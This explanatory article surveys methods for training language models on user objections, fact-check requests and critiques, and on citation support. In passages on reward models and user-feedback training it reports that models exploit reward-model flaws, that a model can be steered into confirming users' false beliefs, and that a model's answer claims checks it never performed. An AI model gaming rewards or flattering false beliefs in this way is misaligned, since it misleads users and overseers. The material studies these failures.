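# Training language models to verify sources and check reasoning from human challenges

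## What counts as a challenge, and how a model can be trained on one

A large language model writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, assigning a probability to each possible next token and picking among them. Developers first train it on a huge body of text. Then, in a phase called post-training, they use example answers and human judgments to adjust it until people find its answers useful. Paid raters supply many of those judgments, but ordinary users also judge answers during chats. They write that a date is wrong, ask where a figure comes from, or point out that a conclusion does not follow. A developer who keeps these replies can train the next version of the model on them, hoping to improve its sourcing and reasoning. Because users did not write the replies as training data, the usefulness of that training depends heavily on interpreting them correctly.

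A *challenge* is a person's response that questions an answer's truth, sources or reasoning. In an *objection*, the person says that the answer is wrong or inadequate, and may correct it. In a *fact-check request*, the person asks the model to check a claim or show its source. A *critique* is a written explanation of what is wrong with an answer, or with one step of its reasoning, and why.

Suppose someone asks a model about a bridge. The model answers that the bridge opened in 1912, citing source A, and that it was the country's longest when it opened because no bridge built in the next decade was longer. One user replies "it was 1921", which is an objection that offers a correction but no evidence. Another user asks where source A gives the date. This is a fact-check request, and the user may well believe the date and only want to see the passage. A third points out that the answer leaves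 out earlier bridges. This is a critique because it identifies the faulty step in the reasoning. An older bridge might have been longer, so comparing the bridge only with later ones can't show that it was the longest when it opened. The conclusion could still be true. The categories overlap a little, since the critique also calls the answer inadequate, but it differs from the first user's objection by giving a reason.

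Two common records of opinion contain less information than any of these replies. A thumbs-down shows that a user disliked an answer but not what they disliked, which may have been the date, the tone or the length. A *preference label* records which of two answers a person judged better. Lambert (2025), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, a textbook on post-training, points out that the chosen answer is often not correct in any absolute sense. It was only judged better than the other answer, and both may be wrong.

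### Four kinds of negative feedback

Researchers who look for feedback in chat logs mostly use a classification from Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend (2024), in *Naturally Occurring Feedback is Common, Extractable and Useful*. One of the three read the first 300 multi-turn conversations in LMSYS-Chat-1M, a public collection of a million chats with 25 models. After the team dropped offensive and non-English chats, 223 remained. Of these, 77 contained feedback, with 101 instances in all. Nine instances were positive, and the other 92 fell into four kinds.

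| Kind | What the user does | Instances | Use in training, according to the researchers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rephrasing | Repeats or rewords the request | 37 | If the second answer is better, the two answers make a preference pair |
| Pointing out an error with a correction | Says the model was wrong and gives information about the error or the fix | 18 | The information about the fix is itself usable |
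| Pointing out an error without a correction | Says only that the model was wrong | 13 | A purely negative example |
| Asking for clarification | Asks for detail or confirmation that the answer should have given | 24 | A milder signal, since the answer was on the right track |

*User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues* (Liu, Zhang and Choi, 2025) keeps the same four kinds and distinguishes the polarity of feedback (good or bad) from its content (what was unsatisfactory).

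The classification is based on how a message is phrased, and its categories only partly match the kinds of challenge. "It was 1921" and the remark about earlier bridges would both count as pointing out an error with a correction, although the first replaces a date and the second criticizes an inference. Asking for clarification would include the question about source A, "Are you sure?" (an example given for the category), and a plain request for a missing detail, which doesn't cast doubt on anything. Rephrasing is the most frequent category and the least informative about whether an answer was true. A user who types the question again was probably dissatisfied, but may have thought the question was badly worded.

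### The vegan pasta

A later study, *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026), describes a type of case that the four kinds handle badly. A user asks for a pasta recipe and later says that it should be vegan. The remark is classified as an error plus a correction because it has that form, but the recipe contained no error. Nothing in the request ruled out cheese, and another person with the same question would have had no complaint. The user has added a preference, so the message is a new instruction.

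The same words would have been an objection if the first message had mentioned a vegan guest. Whether a reply is an objection depends on how it relates to the original request, and wording is a poor guide to that. *From Retrieval to Synthesis* (2026) includes real examples in its collection of student messages to ChatGPT. "No i mean without using boolean" starts with "No", but the student is restating a request that the model had misread. "Write that in simpler words" asks for the same content in another form. Neither student questions whether the answer was true, well sourced or well argued, so neither message is a challenge.

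To separate faults in an answer from one user's preferences, Don-Yehiya and colleagues asked another model whether each piece of feedback would improve the answer for everyone who asked the same question. This filter kept feedback about factual errors, logical flaws, safety problems and crucial omissions, and removed feedback about taste or personal circumstances. It kept 47.9 per cent of the feedback, and a human annotator who reviewed 165 of its verdicts agreed with 86.1 per cent of them. If the filter is roughly right, about half of what looks like negative feedback in a chat log would train a model to treat one user's requirements as faults in the answer.

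The filter is separate from the definition of a challenge, because a challenge can be mistaken. A user who writes "it was 1921" about a bridge that opened in 1912 has challenged the answer, but acting on the challenge would make the answer worse for everyone. Some messages can't be clearly classified. In the 2024 study, a user said they would like to know how the model worked, received a general description, and then asked "Can I make you on my own computer?" The software that searched for feedback marked this as a request for clarification. The human annotator had taken it for a new question, but Don-Yehiya and colleagues conceded that it might equally show that the first answer had left something out.

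### From a reply to a change in the model

A challenge can improve the next answer in a conversation without changing anything else. *The Rise of Verbal Reinforcement Learning* (Tayal, Sharma and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes this use of feedback from training, which changes the model's weights (the numbers that determine its output) and so affects every later conversation. Most of what follows concerns four training methods.

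*Supervised fine-tuning* trains the model to imitate example answers. For a question $x$ and an example answer $y$, it minimises

$$-\sum_t \log \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}),$$

where $\pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$ is the probability that the model, with weights $\theta$, gives to the next token of the example after the question and the tokens so far. The sum shrinks as the model comes to find the example answer more likely.

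To train a model on the first bridge user's objection, a developer needs an answer that gives the date as 1921. Fine-tuning on that answer teaches the model the new date, but not that anyone disputed the old one. If the user was wrong, the model learns a false date. The fact-check request doesn't provide an example answer until someone checks source A. The critique can lead to a rewritten answer that compares the bridge with its predecessors, but the training text omits the reason for the change unless the developer includes the critique. Tayal and colleagues describe methods that do include it, training on the question, the critique and the revised answer together.

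Where a developer puts the corrected answer also affects what the model learns. Attaching it to the original question trains the model to get the date right the first time, while placing it after the objection trains the model in how to respond. Lambert explains that developers exclude the user's words from the sum above, but that some include every answer by the model and others only the last. If every answer is included, training on a raw conversation in which the model states 1912 and then corrects itself also trains it to state 1912.

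Preference labels avoid the need for a perfect answer, since a person only has to say which of two is better. Developers use them to train a *reward model*, a model that scores answers and whose scores then guide further training. The usual form rests on the Bradley-Terry model of paired comparisons, which turns a difference in scores into a probability:

$$P(y_1 \text{ preferred to } y_2 \mid x) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}.$$

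Here $r(x,y)$ is the score of answer $y$ to question $x$. Training adjusts the scores to make the choices people actually made as probable as possible. An answer that scores 2 should beat one that scores 1 in about 73 per cent of comparisons. Scores of 102 and 101 would give the same percentage, because only the difference counts, so no particular score marks an answer as true.

All three bridge replies can end up as the same kind of preference label, which marks the revised answer as better than the original. The label does not record whether the revision won because of the date, the citation or the comparison with older bridges, or because it was longer. The reward model has to infer the reason from many such pairs. Developers usually also discard how strongly raters preferred one answer. Lambert describes early work in which raters marked their preference on an eight-point scale, which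 the developers reduced to a simple choice between the two answers before training the reward model.

*Reinforcement learning* puts a reward to work. The model writes answers, a reward model or some other check scores them, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. The standard objective is to maximise

$$\mathbb{E}_{x,\; y \sim \pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, D_{\mathrm{KL}}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot \mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)\big).$$

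The first term is the average reward. The second is a penalty for drifting away from $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$, the model as it was before this stage. The number $\beta$ sets the size of the penalty, and $D_{\mathrm{KL}}$ measures how far apart the two models' probabilities are. How much of a challenge's detail reaches the model depends on what the reward measures. Usually one score covers the whole answer, so a wrong date, an irrelevant citation and a bad inference are all combined into a single low number. A *process reward*, which scores the reasoning or critique itself, can give a low score to the one step where the comparison with later bridges goes wrong. Human critiques are one source of such scores.

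*Direct preference optimization*, or DPO, skips the separate reward model and trains on the pairs themselves. For a chosen answer $y_c$ and a rejected answer $y_r$, it minimises

$$-\log \sigma\big(\beta\,[\,s(y_c) - s(y_r)\,]\big), \qquad s(y) = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y \mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)}.$$

Here $s(y)$ is positive if answer $y$ has become more likely since training began and negative if it has become less likely. The loss falls as $s$ for the chosen answer rises relative to $s$ for the rejected one. DPO uses only the order of the two answers. As with any preference label, this leaves out who asked for the passage in source A and why the earlier bridges mattered. The gap can also widen while both answers become less likely, if the rejected one falls faster. Lambert reports that some researchers suspect the lost probability moves to answers outside the training data, so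 a model trained to prefer 1921 to 1912 could in principle become more likely to give a third year.

A training method that reduces every reply to "worse than the other answer" loses most of the help a detailed reply can give. A 2026 study by Don-Yehiya and colleagues planted small errors in good answers to hard questions, then asked a model to repair each answer with or without a simulated user's reply. For a small model, Qwen3-8B, a reply that gave the fix raised the share of successful repairs by about 32 percentage points, a reply that only named the problem raised it by 17, and a bare "wrong" raised it by 10. For a stronger model, Gemini 3 Flash, the gains were about 9, 6 and 3 points. The simulated users were always right and the models' weights did not change, so these figures measure the information in a reply, not what training on it would achieve.

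In practice, developers combine the methods. The classic recipe, from OpenAI's InstructGPT, was to fine-tune the model, train a reward model, and then use reinforcement learning. Recent recipes have many more rounds and rely heavily on rewards for results that a program can check, such as the final answer to a mathematics problem.

### Right answers with bad support

A program could also check the bridge's date against a reference list, but a reward for the correct date alone would ignore *support*. A claim has support when the cited passage gives sufficient reason to accept it. Suppose the bridge did open in 1912, but source A is a brochure about its repainting that gives no opening date. The answer is right but has no support. Now suppose the bridge opened in 1921, and source A is a respected engineering history that misprints the year as 1912. The answer is wrong, but a careful reader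 of the passage would have accepted it. The reward would give the first answer full marks and the second none, even though only the second has support.

*Justification-sensitive generation* means producing answers under training that rewards sound sources and reasoning as well as a correct or pleasing result. Under such training, the first answer would lose credit for its citation, and the second would keep credit for its citation but lose credit for its date. Citations need their own credit because a model that earns full reward despite an irrelevant citation has no reason to read its sources, and a reader who opens one will find no support there. A good citation should therefore earn credit even when the answer is false, though one can object that such an answer should earn nothing because it misinforms the reader. Correctness must be rewarded too, because a reward for support alone would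 leave the misprint uncorrected. The same distinction applies to reasoning. Even if the bridge really was the country's longest, that would not improve the argument from later bridges.

Writing such a reward requires care about what counts as bad support. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) distinguishes a source that does not exist from a real one that fails to back the claim, and a program that tests web links catches only the first kind. *DEEPRUBRIC* (2026), a method for training research agents, uses a *judge model* (a language model that grades answers) to decide whether a sentence needs a citation and whether the cited snippet contains key information from the sentence. This test is weaker than checking whether the snippet supports the sentence, so a brochure that mentions the opening ceremony but not the year might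 pass.

All of these rewards depend at some point on human labels, which can have different kinds of problems. *Label noise* means errors that don't favour any particular kind of answer, as when a tired rater clicks the wrong button. *Label bias* means errors that lean the same way and so don't average out, as when raters keep choosing the longer answer whether or not it is right. *Disagreement* means that competent people judge the same answer differently, and neither need be mistaken. For example, one historian may date the bridge's opening from the first traffic, and another from the official ceremony.

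## Learning from the words of an objection

Several training methods use the wording of an objection, which a preference label leaves out. They differ most in what happens when the user is wrong. Some train the model on a revised answer only if it passes an independent test, while others train it on whatever the objection produces. The experiments cover programs, mathematics, logic puzzles, stories and everyday chat. None scores an answer's citations, and only some measure whether answers are correct rather than pleasing.

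### Rewriting the answer

*Learning from Natural Language Feedback* (Chen, Scheurer and colleagues, 2024) sets out a four-step pattern, called imitation learning from language feedback, that later rewriting methods share.

1. The model answers a question.
2. A person writes a critique of the answer, with advice on how to fix it.
3. A second model reads the question, the answer and the critique, and writes several revisions. A filter discards the poor ones.
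4. Developers fine-tune the original model on a surviving revision, showing it only the question.

Because the critique is missing from the fourth step, the model has to learn to give the better answer at the first attempt.

The method's derivation assumes that the critic gives high-quality feedback. Chen and colleagues start from an ideal model that gives each answer a probability proportional to $\exp(\beta R)$, where $R$ is the answer's quality. Nobody can sample from that model, so the method uses the revisions in place of its answers. An exact calculation would weight each revision according to how likely the procedure was to produce it, but nobody can compute that likelihood either. Chen and colleagues treat it as roughly constant "due to the high quality of human feedback", which reduces the problem to fine-tuning on the best revision for each question.

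The researchers had good grounds for the assumption in their programming experiment. They used CodeGen-Mono, a model with 6.1 billion parameters, and 974 short Python tasks, each with three unit tests (small programs that check the output). The model failed all 30 attempts on 321 of the tasks. For each of these, paid annotators picked a failed program, explained what was wrong and wrote a repair. The researchers checked every critique for correctness and kept 195 sets of program, critique and repair, which cost $23 and took 27 minutes each on average. They trained the revising model on examples from 44 tasks. It then found a working repair for 61 per cent of another 128 tasks, which gave the researchers 78 programs for the final fine-tuning.

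After that training, 36 per cent of the model's programs for 100 held-out tasks passed all the tests, up from 26 per cent. Fine-tuning instead on the annotators' repairs gave 33 per cent, and fine-tuning on the dataset's own reference solutions gave 22 per cent. Chen and colleagues suggest that the model learned more easily from revisions because they resembled programs it already tended to write. When GPT-3.5 wrote both the critiques and the repairs, the best result was 25 per cent. The content of the critiques also mattered. In a trial before any fine-tuning, at least one of ten attempted repairs worked 13.8 per cent of the time with the right critique and 4.0 per cent of the time with a critique of some other program.

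In this experiment, a mistaken critique might waste an attempt, but it could not put a program that failed the unit tests into the training data. Most objections come without such a safeguard. The tests also measure correctness directly, so the result concerns accuracy rather than general helpfulness.

Chen and colleagues had no such test for their other task, summarising Reddit posts. Annotators described the most important shortcoming, such as a factual error, a missing point or poor coherence, in each of 5,000 summaries by GPT-3. A language model then estimated how likely each of five revisions was to have incorporated the critique, and the highest-scoring revision became the training example. This filter measures agreement with the critic, so a revision that adopted a false correction would pass easily. Human evaluators judged the resulting summaries on overall quality, which includes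 accuracy, and found them at least as good as those of a model fine-tuned on human-written summaries.

A user can also skip the critique and edit the answer directly. *Coactive learning* is the general name for learning from such edits. It assumes only that the edited answer is better than the original, not that it is the best possible, so a small improvement is enough. The edit replaces both the critique and the revision, which removes the risk that a second model misunderstands the complaint. However, if a user mistakenly changes 1912 to 1921, the error goes directly into the training example.

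### Rewriting with the help of real users

Unlike Chen and colleagues' annotators, people who object during ordinary chats have no instructions, pay or anyone checking their work. *WildFeedback* (Shi, Wang and colleagues, 2024) built training pairs from such people's messages in WildChat, a public collection of conversations with ChatGPT. GPT-4 looked for nine signs of dissatisfaction, including factual errors, poor style, insufficient detail and unrealistic expectations, and found at least one in 13,582 of 148,715 multi-turn conversations. Its verdicts on dissatisfaction agreed only moderately with those of human annotators (a Cohen's kappa of 0.50, where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement), but the humans did not agree with one another much better.

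For each conversation with feedback, GPT-4 then summarised what the user wanted, for instance "concise and direct answers", and wrote a new answer with that summary among its instructions. Shi and colleagues labelled the new answer as preferred and the one that had annoyed the user as rejected, which produced 20,281 pairs. They also made further sets in which smaller models wrote both answers.

The summary turns every objection into a preference. That works when a user wants the pasta to be vegan, because the user is the authority on that. But "It was 1921" could become "the user wants the opening date given as 1921", and a new answer that gave that date would enter the data as the better one even if the date was wrong. The quality check would not catch the error, because it uses the user's summarised wishes as a checklist. Shi and colleagues had GPT-4 compare the two answers in 500 sampled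 pairs this way, and over 70 per cent of the answers that GPT-4 had written for these users matched the checklist better. Without the checklist, GPT-4 often chose the answer written without knowing the user's wishes. GPT-4 may be a poor judge of what people like, or some of the wishes may have made the answers worse, but we can't tell which from the pairs alone.

In the version presented at ACL 2026, Shi and colleagues report that models fine-tuned on these pairs matched users' preferences significantly better on both established benchmarks and the checklist test. The checklist measures whether people got what they asked for, so a false answer can still score well.

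Jin, Xu and colleagues (2025), in *The Era of Real-World Human Interaction*, stay closer to the original method by having the model revise its own answer after reading the user's follow-up. They also used WildChat, and found that 26.5 per cent of user messages repeated a request with some feedback. To avoid training on ChatGPT's answers, they kept only the users' messages and had Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct write new answers to fit around them. The follow-ups are real, but they respond to answers the users never received. For example, a user who wrote "it was 1921" may have been correcting a date that the new answer does not contain.

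Jin and colleagues paired each revised answer with the original for DPO, and included a short description of the user's tastes drawn from past chats. Before training, they dropped every revision that a reward model scored below the original, and used a further filter to remove low-quality pairs. They also ran a control in which the model wrote new answers without seeing its first answer or the user's feedback.

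| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | Held-out WildChat turns | AlpacaEval 2.0 | Arena-Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 32.5 | 20.9 | 21.3 |
| Trained on rewrites made without the feedback | 46.3 | 34.7 | 50.0 |
| Trained on rewrites guided by the feedback | 52.0 | 35.2 | 51.2 |

The first column of results gives the percentage of turns on which OpenAI's o3 model, asked to judge as the user would, preferred the answer over ChatGPT's original. The other two columns show results on general tests of helpfulness, judged by GPT-4 Turbo. On the WildChat turns, 13.8 of the 19.5 points gained came without any user's objection. On the general tests, the objections added 0.5 and 1.2 points. Any benefit from the users' words was mostly a better fit to those users. Ten human participants preferred the trained model's answers to the original model's in 72.6 per cent of comparisons, but neither they nor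 the judge models scored factual accuracy separately.

The filters mattered more than the words of the feedback. Without them, the gains from user-guided rewriting shrank to 2.5 points on the WildChat turns and 3.3 on the general tests. Jin and colleagues attribute this to poor prompts, harmful feedback and feedback that contradicted the user's earlier requests. Other researchers dispute whether feedback from real users helps at all. A reward model can reject an incoherent or unhelpful revision, but it has no source for checking facts such as the opening date of a bridge.

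Jin and colleagues did measure correctness in a separate mathematics experiment with simulated users. They took 10,000 faulty solutions from a dataset in which people had marked each step as right or wrong. The simulated user pointed out an error without suggesting a fix, with remarks such as "Step 3 seems incomplete or has an error". Training on the revisions raised average accuracy on four reasoning benchmarks from 26.5 to 31.8 per cent. Two of the four test science and general knowledge, so the benefit went beyond mathematics. This is better evidence about reasoning than the chat results, but the simulated user relied on human labels, so there was almost always a real error to find. The experiment also compared the trained model only with the untrained one, so it doesn't show how much the model would have gained by simply trying the problems again.

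### Comparing the model with and without the follow-up

Kleine Buening, Hübotter and colleagues (2026), in *Aligning Language Models from User Interactions*, do without a revised answer. They take the answer the model has already given and compute the probability of each of its tokens twice, once from the conversation so far and once with the user's next message added to the prompt. With $x$ for the conversation, $y_i$ for a token of the answer and $f$ for the follow-up, the training signal is

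$$A_i = \log \frac{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, f, y_{<i})}{\pi_\theta(y_i \mid x, y_{<i})}.$$

A positive value makes the token more likely, and a negative value makes it less likely. The method is a form of *self-distillation*, because the model given the follow-up acts as the teacher for the same model without it.

Suppose the model gives "1912" a probability of 0.6 as the bridge's opening date, and adding the user's objection, "it was 1921", to the prompt lowers that probability to 0.1. The signal is $\log(0.1/0.6)$, or about −1.8, so training suppresses the token. If the model writes "1921" in another sample, and the objection raises that token's probability from 0.05 to 0.7, the signal is about +2.6 and training reinforces it. Both signals depend on how much the objection shifts the model's probabilities, not on when the bridge opened. If the objection lowered the probability of "1912" only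 from 0.6 to 0.55, the signal would be −0.09 and training would barely change the model.

The method thus works only as well as the model's judgment of which users to believe. The teacher's prompt encourages belief, since it presents the follow-up as a future message and adds the instruction "Use this to guide your answer to the user prompt". Kleine Buening and colleagues also give a theoretical account in which training increases the user's hidden reward in the conversation, under idealised assumptions about how users reply and how the model interprets them. That reward measures what the user wants, and a user with a false belief about a bridge may well want that belief confirmed.

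Their main example is a case in which the user can't be mistaken. A user asks whether water is wet and wants a yes or no, the model replies "YES, water is wet", and the user complains that they had asked for YES or NO only. The comparison gives lower scores to the extra words. It can also separate relevant messages from irrelevant ones. When a user who had asked for an email next asked for 27 times 4, the signal was close to zero on every token. This does not filter out a false correction, because a false correction is relevant.

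The main experiment used real users' messages from about 14,000 of the conversations that Shi and colleagues had selected. These contained about 50,000 answers with follow-ups. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the answers, but the models being trained were smaller ones from the Qwen and Olmo families. Qwen3-8B improved from 49.3 to 51.9 on AlpacaEval 2.0 and from 83.9 to 85.0 per cent on IFEval, which tests how well a model follows precise instructions. Qwen3-4B gained much more on AlpacaEval, rising from 37.9 to 46.1, but fell from 9.0 to 7.8 on a set of hard mathematics and coding prompts.

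Kleine Buening and colleagues ran two controls. In the first, plain fine-tuning of Qwen3-4B on the logged answers cut its AlpacaEval score to 18.9, so the gains did not come from imitating ChatGPT. In the second, they trained Qwen3-8B on a random sample of WildChat instead of the selected, feedback-rich conversations. It scored 50.7 on AlpacaEval and lost 0.6 points on the hard prompts, so the feedback-rich conversations helped, though training on unselected ones did little harm.

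The closest thing to a measure of factual accuracy was MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of knowledge and reasoning. Qwen3-8B's score moved from 62.5 to 63.3 per cent and Qwen3-4B's from 58.1 to 58.0. These results show that learning from users' follow-ups did not damage general knowledge, but not whether the models became more accurate on the points users had disputed, which might be few among 50,000 messages about tone, format and length.

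In a further experiment, with simulated users, Qwen3-4B learned to write short, casual answers, then changed its style back when the simulated user's taste flipped after 250 exchanges. Users would want a model to adapt this way on matters of taste. But the researchers acknowledge that the method does not distinguish benign signals from adversarial ones and that users could exploit it to steer a model. A user who sincerely holds a false belief could also steer the model, without meaning to exploit it.

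### Training on answers together with their feedback

Tayal and colleagues warn that any training that shows the model a critique next to the revised answer may teach it to follow critiques indiscriminately, including wrong ones. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (Luo, Liu and colleagues, 2025) avoids this particular risk by putting the feedback before the question and training the model to write the answer that received it. Bad answers are then useful examples, because the model learns them as the sort that draw complaints. When someone later uses the model, the prompt begins with the feedback they would like to give, such as "correct and clear", and the model writes an answer to match.

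In the ideal case, the trained model $\pi_\theta$ follows

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x, f) \;\propto\; \pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(f \mid x, y),$$

where $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the original model and $P(f \mid x, y)$ is the chance that answer $y$ would draw feedback $f$. The formula shows what happens when many people share a mistake. Suppose the bridge opened in 1912, the original model gives 1912 with probability 0.6 and 1921 with probability 0.4, and most readers believe in 1921, so that 30 per cent would approve of the first answer and 90 per cent of the second. The products are 0.18 and 0.36. A request for an answer that readers would approve of now gives the false date two times out of three.

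Luo and colleagues say this cannot happen if the feedback is not deceptive. To meet that condition, they had GPT-5-nano write all the feedback. They trained Qwen2.5-7B, mostly on problems from a collection of 251,000 in mathematics, and kept one correct and one incorrect answer by the model for each problem. Training on these answers with their feedback raised average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks from 27.0 to 28.8 per cent, while fine-tuning on only the correct answers reached 30.4 per cent. They then had the model write new answers to match favourable feedback, collected feedback on those answers and trained it again, which raised accuracy to 38.7 per cent. GRPO, a common reinforcement learning method that scores each answer relative to others to the same question, reached 38.4 per cent with numerical scores from the same GPT-5-nano.

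Keeping the words yielded only equal accuracy, but the model had clearly learned what they meant. On one mathematics benchmark, it was right 68.5 per cent of the time when the prompt contained praise and 17.1 per cent when it contained a damning review. With feedback about length, prompts that asked for concise answers led to shorter and shorter ones over successive rounds, until training became unstable.

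In another comparison, GPT-5-nano wrote feedback in two styles, a casual user's and a professional reviewer's. Accuracy was 2.5 points lower with the user style (32.8 against 35.3 per cent). Luo and colleagues conclude that cheap, plentiful user feedback could be a practical source of training data. However, the comparison tested only the vague, chatty style of user feedback. It did not test the effect of users knowing less mathematics than reviewers, because the same model wrote both kinds of feedback.

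### Rewarding the second attempt

*Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026) combines written critiques with a separate reward for correct answers. The model attempts a problem, reads a critique and tries again. Rewarding both attempts improved the second, but on most tasks the model's first attempts were no better than after ordinary reinforcement learning. The model had learned to use a critique, which it would not have when answering a new question.

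Their self-distillation method trains the model to produce the second attempt when it sees only the original problem. How strongly it does so depends on

$$A = R(\text{second attempt}) - \text{average } R \text{ of the first attempts},$$

where $R$ is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one. If one in four first attempts was right, a correct second attempt scores 0.75 and training reinforces it. An incorrect one scores −0.25 and training suppresses it. The comparison with first attempts matters because a good critique may make every second attempt correct. Subtracting the second attempts' own average would then leave zero, and the model would learn nothing from its best corrections.

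This score depends on whether the answer is correct, unlike the comparison of token probabilities in the previous method. If a user wrongly insisted on 1921 and the model gave way, the second attempt would be wrong and training would discourage it. However, someone must already know the right answer. In a dispute about a bridge, a developer who knew the answer could train the model on it directly, and the critique would mainly help the model find a good way to reach it.

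Song and colleagues' other method trains the model to predict the critique as well as training it on the usual rewards, so the model has something to learn from even when every attempt fails.

A Qwen model with 235 billion parameters wrote the critiques, and the learner was Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table gives the percentage of problems that Llama solved on its first attempt, without a critique.

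| Task | Before training | GRPO without critiques | Self-distillation | Predicting critiques |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Knights and Knaves (logic puzzles) | 5.8 | 37.3 | 80.2 | 88.0 |
| Shortest Path (grid puzzles) | 3.4 | 38.5 | 83.0 | 90.5 |
| MATH500 | 37.6 | 55.8 | 59.8 | 63.6 |
| AIME 2024 (competition problems) | 2.5 | 4.2 | 5.8 | 5.8 |

The mathematics figures are for models trained on the DeepMath dataset. The gains were largest on puzzles, where the test problems closely resembled the training problems. After ordinary reinforcement learning, the model answered "infeasible" for every grid puzzle. A critique that named a legal move it had overlooked corrected this. In an ablation, Song and colleagues replaced each critique with a bare statement that the previous answer was correct or incorrect. Self-distillation then did much worse, so the explanations in the critiques contributed to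 the gains.

These measurements of correctness are the strongest in this group of studies, but they cover only final answers. In one of the paper's examples, a puzzle about five islanders who each either always lie or always tell the truth, the model had trusted one islander because of that islander's own statement. The critique pointed out the circularity and suggested testing assumptions. On its second attempt, the model identified all five islanders correctly, but it only mentioned a truth table and a test for contradictions, without carrying out either, before stating the result. A reward for the final answer gives this attempt full marks, and self-distillation would train the model to write more like it.

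### Teaching a reward model what an expert thinks

Many questions have no answer key, and experts can't read every answer that a model writes in training. In *Efficiently Aligning Language Models with Online Natural Language Feedback*, Ye and Benton (2026) use a reward model, about as strong as the model in training, to score answers in the expert's place. The expert reviews a sample of the answers in writing, and the researchers use these critiques to improve the reward model. After some time, the model in training starts to exploit flaws in the reward model, so its scores keep rising while the expert's opinion of its answers falls. The researchers then collect new reviews of the latest answers, update the reward model and continue training.

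They tried this on two tasks. Qwen3-8B wrote short stories, with Claude Opus 4.1 as the expert, and Claude Haiku 4.5 wrote plans for experiments in AI alignment research, with Claude Opus 4.5 as the expert. No human gave feedback for either task. For comparison, they also trained each model directly on the expert's scores. This took on the order of 100,000 reviews and raised the average score by 39 points out of 100 for the stories and 18 for the plans. For each method that needed fewer reviews, they report how much of this improvement it recovered.

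Fine-tuning the stand-in on the expert's written reviews worked best. It recovered the whole improvement with a tenth of the reviews for the research plans and a third for the stories. For the stories, it also recovered about 80 per cent with up to 20 times fewer reviews. Putting a scoring guide based on the reviews into the stand-in's prompt took even fewer reviews, about 3,000 for the stories, but recovered only 35 per cent of the improvement in both cases. For the research plans, this was no better than the 39 per cent recovered by a stand-in that had received no expert feedback.

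In the story task, the expert's written feedback mattered more than the scores. A stand-in trained only on the scores became exploitable within 200 training steps after every update, while one trained on the written feedback without the scores did as well as one trained on both. This is encouraging for using human critiques, since people often find it easier to explain a fault than to score it consistently.

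The savings are large compared with 100,000 reviews, but the remaining reviews would still be a lot of work for people. The fine-tuning runs that used the fewest reviews began with 3,000 and added 1,500 at each update. If a human expert took 27 minutes over each, as Chen and colleagues' annotators did over a short program, the first batch alone would take 1,350 hours. The experiments also can't reveal an expert's mistakes, because the expert's score is their only measure of success. If the expert were wrong about what makes a research plan sound, a model that had learned the same error would count as having closed the gap.

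## Training a model to back its claims with sources

The user who asked where source A gives the bridge's opening date wanted a passage that answers the question. To train a model to provide such passages, a developer needs a definition of a good citation and many judgments of whether citations meet it. Paid workers made those judgments in 2021 and 2022, while methods from 2026 use models as judges for most of them.

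### What support requires

To judge whether a claim has support, a reader has to keep four questions apart:

- Does the source exist?
- Does the passage contain the claim, or something that implies it?
- Is the source reliable on this subject?
- Is the claim true?

For a source to support a claim, the source must be real, a passage in it must state or imply the claim, and there must be good enough grounds to trust it. A supported claim can still be false, as the misprinted history showed. The table applies the questions to a bridge that opened in 1912, and then to a more unusual case.

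| Claim and citation | Source exists? | Contains the claim? | Reliable? | True? | Support? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Opened in 1912", citing an invented book | No | – | – | Yes | No |
| "Opened in 1912", citing a brochure about repainting | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | No |
| "Opened in 1912", citing an anonymous forum post | Yes | Yes | No | Yes | No |
| "Opened in 1921", citing a respected history with a misprint | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | Yes |
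| "Firemen burn houses that contain controversial books", citing a page about the novel *Fahrenheit 451* | Yes | Only about the novel | Yes | No | No |

The firemen example is real. Menick, Trebacz and colleagues (2022), in *Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes*, report that a model gave this answer and that their raters marked it as supported. Under their instructions, raters had to require evidence "sufficient to convince you that the whole answer is true" and reject any answer they knew to be false. Their comments suggest that they could see the claim was not true but accepted it because the quotation matched it so well.

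A program can often check whether a source exists, and a careful reader can tell whether a passage contains the claim. Judging whether the source is reliable and the claim is true may take an expert with time for research. Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) collected references in *WebGPT* partly because raters find it much easier to judge how well sources support a claim than whether an arbitrary claim is true, and they agree more often about support. For the same reason, most rewards for citations mainly test whether the passage contains the claim, and a model can pass that test by accurately quoting an unreliable source.

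### Citation recall and precision

*Citation recall* is the share of claims needing a source that their citations support. *Citation precision* is the share of citations that are relevant to the claims they accompany. Suppose an answer about the bridge makes five claims that need a source and gives six citations. Five of the citations are relevant, and together they support four of the claims. The remaining claim, about construction cost, cites only the repainting brochure. Recall is 4/5, or 0.80, and precision is 5/6, or about 0.83.

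A model can raise recall by attaching every page it has found to every sentence, but this lowers precision. It can also score 1.00 on both by making a single safe claim with one good citation and leaving out everything else the reader wanted to know. Developers therefore also test the answer's content.

### How human checking became training data

Google's LaMDA, a dialogue model with up to 137 billion parameters, learned to check claims by imitating people who had checked them. In *LaMDA*, Thoppilan, De Freitas and colleagues (2022) had crowdworkers chat with the model, or read earlier chats, and decide whether each reply made a claim that needed a source. Claims that three workers already knew to be true counted as common knowledge. For the rest, a worker sent queries to a search system, a calculator and a translator, then rewrote the reply to fit the results, adding a web address for anything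 from the open web. The resulting dataset covered 4,000 conversations with 40,000 turns.

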